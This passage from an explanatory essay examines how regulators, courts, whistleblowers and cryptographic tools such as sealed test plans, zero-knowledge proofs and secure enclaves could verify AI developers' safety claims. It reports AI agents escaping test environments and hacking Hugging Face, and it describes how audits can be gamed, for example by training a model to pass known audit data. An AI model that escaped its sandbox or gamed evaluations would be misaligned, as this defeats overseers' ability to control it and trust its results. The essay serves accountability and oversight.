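Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job at a developer, and that rules stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, for example after a major update to the model. A nonprofit body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, similar to the board that has overseen auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal.

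The proposal's weak point is that few people have the skills to do the audits, and many of them work for developers. Its authors warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise or fall behind the technology. Several of the authors work for organisations that could perform or sell such checks, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They may still be right that the checks are needed, but lawmakers should hear from others before deciding who qualifies as an auditor.

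### What a subpoena can reach

A developer can refuse a voluntary evaluator but can be forced by a court to comply with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records or give evidence. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), sent to OpenAI in August after the attack on Hugging Face, contains 16 requests, some of which could help test OpenAI's public assurances.

| What Alabama demanded | What the records could test |
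| --- | --- |
| A detailed description of every safety measure in the tests that led to the attack, with supporting documents | Claims about strict procedures |
| All materials on how OpenAI discovered the attack | Claims about monitoring |
| All documents on other cases in which OpenAI's models entered systems without permission | Statements about how rare such incidents are |
| All materials on policies for testing models safely, including concerns that such policies were missing | Compliance with the company's own rules |
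| The names of staff who raised concerns about the safety or security of model testing, and the related documents | What the company knew when it reassured the public |

The state asked for all earlier versions of each document, including drafts. If someone had changed "the monitoring failed" to "we identified opportunities to strengthen monitoring", investigators could see both versions and ask who made the change. If a relevant document no longer exists, OpenAI has to explain who destroyed it, when and why. It must also preserve its records, send anything relevant that it finds later and provide a signed statement that it has complied.

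OpenAI can still withhold legally privileged communications, such as requests for advice from its lawyers, though it must list what it withholds and explain why. It can also ask a court to narrow the demand, and would have grounds to do so, because the request for "all materials" on the unreleased model involved in the attack could cover tests that had nothing to do with hacking.

California's experience shows that the power to demand records doesn't guarantee getting them. In late September, California Attorney General Bonta announced a subpoena in a wider inquiry into OpenAI's security incidents (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In the lawsuit he filed about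 seven weeks later, Bonta alleged that OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with only some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and that it had refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI denies stonewalling. Myrow reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the company says it briefed Bonta's office several times and has not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can give many briefings and few documents. Seven weeks is also a short time for a large search of internal records. But investigators need the original evidence to check what they are told in a briefing, so the number of briefings doesn't answer the state's complaint. The inquiry did at least produce OpenAI's count of how often it had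 lost control of its agents.

### Federal demands and lawsuits

In October 2026, the FTC sent civil investigative demands, its version of a subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and plans to send demands to other organisations later. Records held by others could be especially useful because investigators could compare them with the developer's own. The demands are part of an industry-wide investigation. Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls it the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents.

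The FTC generally must keep the material it receives confidential while it investigates. The public may learn nothing unless the agency brings a case or announces a settlement, so a developer's misleading claim can stay uncorrected for years after investigators have read the evidence against it.

A lawsuit can reveal more. In discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, each side can demand relevant documents and question the other's witnesses under oath. A lawyer can ask an engineer whether the company ran any other tests, which a reader of a system card can't do. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in California's case could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". But judges often let companies keep trade secrets sealed, and much of the evidence may never become public if the parties settle before trial.

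Discovery also comes too late for some accusers. In most federal securities cases, investors can't get documents until the judge decides that their complaint is strong enough to proceed, so they must describe in some detail how a statement was misleading before they can see the records that would prove it. Nektar's investors ran into this kind of difficulty when they couldn't show what the company's drug trial would have found without one unusual result. State attorneys general can use subpoenas before they sue, which is a large advantage in cases about test results.

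### The European AI Office

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can require developers of general-purpose models to answer questions and hand over documents. It sent its first formal requests on August 29, 2026, less than four weeks after gaining the power to enforce the rules. One set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

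If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself. The office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code if necessary, and the developer can be fined for refusing. This is the only check described here that combines the power to demand records with an express power to test the model, so the office could in principle read a developer's biology results and then try to reproduce them. It has not announced any Article 92 evaluations so far.

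Its inquiries into this year's incidents have gone more slowly. In early November, the office again asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their models had escaped from test environments and which incidents had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her saying that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and the office can't use legal powers to obtain records that a developer never made.

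The companies may dispute whether the rules apply. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the office won't apply the Act to testing as such, but that the Act does apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. A court may have to decide. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. So far the Commission has confirmed only the requests for information.

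### Protection for employees who report

Employees are often the only people who know that a published summary leaves something out. California's SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer can't use a contract to stop them from reporting to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues with authority over the matter, and can't punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law on transparency. That law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the protection covers an employee who reports that a system card misleads the public about such a risk.

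Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that their whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That is a higher standard of proof than usual in civil cases.

SB 53's protection is narrow in other ways. A press officer who noticed that a launch post contradicted the test results might not count as responsible for safety risks, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations to the government. SB 53 doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist. It also covers only employees, so it would not free a contractor or an outside evaluator from a nondisclosure agreement with the developer.

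An insider's report can make the government's other powers much more effective. In the nerve-agent version of the invented test, the attorney general might never think to ask about languages other than English, but an engineer who had run the 100 missing attempts could tell the state which log to request.

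## Can a result be verified without publishing the model or the data?

Developers have good reasons to keep secret much of the evidence behind a system card. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards. Test questions lose their value once they leak into training data, and a transcript in which a model plans a nerve-agent attack is itself dangerous. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but the companies withheld the methods and exact dates of discovery.

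An outsider can check some claims without seeing the model or the data. A developer can seal its test plan in advance, prove a score mathematically, or run the test inside hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other.

### Sealing a test plan

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files that share a string. A developer that publishes a hash therefore commits itself to a file without showing it. Someone might work out the contents of a short or predictable file by hashing every plausible version and comparing the results with the published hash, so the developer first adds a long random number to the file and reveals both later.

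Anthropic used hash commitments in April 2026, after its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unfixed software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, published hashes of some of their undisclosed reports. They promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the affected party about the flaw. They also pointed out that a hash does not prove what a file contains, so an unreleased document "could be empty".

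The same method works for a safety evaluation. In the invented bomb-making test, the developer would go through four steps:

1. It writes a plan that identifies the 500 requests, the scoring code and the model version by their hashes. The plan also contains a decision rule: the model needs extra safeguards if it gives usable instructions in more than 5% of attempts.
2. It adds a random number, hashes the plan and publishes the hash in a public log that someone else runs.
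3. It runs the test. The model gives usable instructions in 4 of 400 attempts in English and 36 of 100 in other languages, or 8% overall, so it needs the safeguards.
4. It gives an auditor the plan, the random number, the requests, the code and the test logs. The auditor hashes the files again and compares the results with the published hash.

Suppose the developer tries to avoid the safeguards after seeing the 8%.

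| What the developer does | What the auditor finds |
| --- | --- |
| Changes the threshold in the plan to 10% | The plan no longer matches the published hash |
| Deletes the 100 requests in other languages and reports 1% | The file of requests no longer matches the hash in the plan |
| Hands over all 500 requests but the logs for only 400 | 100 requests have no result |
| Invents harmless answers for the bad attempts | Nothing, unless the auditor runs those requests again on the sealed model |

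A hash of the weights also shows which version of a model earned a score. If Meta had published a hash for the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that scored well on the chatbot leaderboard, people who downloaded the public version could have confirmed that theirs was a different model.

Researchers have started to seal their plans for tests of AI models. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a system that recomputes the hash of each plan whenever anyone changes the project's files. But a hash can't show when someone wrote a plan. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the dates come from the researchers' own computer, with a copy on GitHub. The researchers also disclose that three early runs led them to replace one criterion. They say they formally sealed the new one only after reading the results,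 although their records show that they had written it down before the other 17 runs. A public log would establish the date, but only the researchers could explain why they changed the criterion.

### What happened before the seal

A sealed plan doesn't reveal any tests the developer ran before sealing it. A developer might try eight ways of measuring how often its model deceives users and get rates from 2% to 11%. It could then seal a plan that uses only the 2% method, run that test again and give the auditor full access to the plan and the second run, and the auditor would find nothing wrong. The second run gives some protection, because a rate that was low by luck would probably be higher the next time. But it probably wouldn't expose a method that produced a low rate because it elicited very little deception, since that method would produce about 2% again.

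The developer could also seal eight plans and open only the most flattering one. To prevent this, the log would have to number each developer's plans, and the developer would have to open or account for all of them. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a similar rule for testing AI research agents, under which every audit started, finished or not, uses up part of a fixed allowance for error. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for researchers to report how many prompts they tried beforehand and on which models. Researchers could still lie, but they would be making a clear false statement instead of silently omitting the information.

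A better safeguard is to seal the plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried its methods on 14 models, then fixed its data, settings and rules for excluding results on March 25, 2026. It applied the plan to six models that came out later and so could not have been tried in advance. A developer has early versions of its own models, so it would have to seal the plan before training starts or let an outsider write it.

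### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI evaluation, the statement could be that a model whose weights have a particular hash gets a particular score on a particular test.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer converts its model into a fixed series of arithmetic operations and publishes a hash of the weights. It then runs the model on each test question and produces a proof that those weights and operations gave that output. Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the weights. With a further proof, the developer can combine the outputs into one score and keep the individual answers private.

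This was far too slow for commercial models. The largest language model in the demonstration had only 250,000 parameters (individual weights), yet each proof took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte file. Checking a proof took less than three seconds. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token needed its own proof, so a 200-token answer would have taken more than six days to prove on one machine, though several machines could have shared the work.

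Newer methods are much faster. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. The estimates come from adding up the times for separate parts of the calculation on artificial data, not from a full audit of a working model. The proof covers how well a model predicts a text of 512 tokens. An auditor could use this to test how readily a model produces a refusal, but not how it behaves during hours of hacking. A model with 13 billion parameters is also only about 1% of the size of one with a trillion.

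The developer must fix the model's weights before it learns the test questions. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) used advance knowledge of the audit data to build a model that passed with over 99% accuracy, with every proof valid, but scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable to this attack, some because they relied on public test data. Similarly, a developer could train a model to refuse an auditor's 500 known requests and little else, then prove that it refused them all.

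Liang and colleagues avoid this by having the auditor choose the texts after the developer has committed to the weights. But the developer then sees the texts, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model. The method's cryptography also depends on the assumption that nobody can efficiently solve a mathematical problem called the discrete logarithm. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't named the algorithms affected by their December findings, so outsiders can't tell whether that assumption still holds.

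### Running the test in secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The computer's chip contains a secret key, which it uses to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave. The signed hash, called an attestation, lets people elsewhere check which program will handle their data before they send any.

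Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to test a model. The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation, then send in the encrypted model and test. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model, test questions and scoring code to the result. Later, the developer can run the model in another enclave and give users evidence that their answers come from the audited version. That would address the risk of a developer testing one model and releasing another.

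The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three tests on Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Compressing the model to fit it into the enclave lowered its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 59% to 51%. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, against $0.12 on the kind of graphics chip normally used for AI, and took about 100 times as long. Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost.

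Graphics chips with built-in enclaves have since removed much of that cost. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial in which the British institute and Anthropic used such a chip with an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. The first test of a leading developer's private model followed in August 2026, when *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way. AVERI used unreleased requests from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own requests for content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google could not see the requests or the model's answers, and the testers could not see the weights.

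The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), explains how each side could also protect its code. Each had to approve the other's program before it ran. Either could redact secret parts of its code if software confirmed that they used only approved functions, none of which could send data out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review were now the main obstacle.

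The pilot did not fully meet this standard. Gemini depended on private Google code that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI accepted that not all of it could be inspected or checked against the list. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against them. Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test, and its services also signed and verified the attestation. The model ran on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many chips working together. The participants wrote the report themselves and left out Gemini's safety scores, so the pilot showed that such a test is possible but gave the public no information about how safe the model is.

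| Method | What a successful check proves | Can the questions stay secret from the developer? | What readers must still trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed plan | The developer hasn't changed the plan since publishing the hash | No, if it runs the test itself | That the results are real and that no other plans or trial runs are missing |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights with this hash get this score on this test | No, in the systems described here | The cryptography, and that the developer fixed the weights before seeing the questions |
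| Secure enclave | This software ran this test on this model and got this score | Yes | The chip maker, and any code that nobody could inspect |

### What a verified score leaves open

Any of these methods could support the sentence "In 400 attempts in English, the model gave usable instructions only 4 times," but the sentence would still mislead readers about the other 100 attempts. Verification might even make it more misleading, because readers could take "cryptographically verified" to mean that the model is safe. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificates as a broader guarantee of safety.

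The methods also can't show that the testers tried hard enough. Meta, for example, got low hacking scores by testing models without tools. An enclave would have certified those scores, even though other researchers later got far higher ones on some of the same tests by adding tools. A sealed plan can at least record the model's tools and number of attempts, so a specialist can judge whether they were adequate. Outside evaluators who write their own tests, as in the Gemini pilot, can also decide how hard to push the model.

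A valid proof also does not show that a test measures the danger it is supposed to measure. A developer could have proved its model's score on SWE-bench Verified while the model was partly remembering answers from its training. Secret questions reduce that problem, but experts would still have to compare a written virology exam with real laboratory work to learn whether the exam is a good proxy for that work.

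Someone also has to judge whether the published sentence is fair, though a sealed plan can make that easier. The developer could include its summary in the plan, with blanks for the numbers: "The model gave usable instructions in __ of 500 attempts, including __ of 100 in languages other than English." If the developer published a different sentence after seeing the results, the auditor would have both versions and could ask why the wording had changed.
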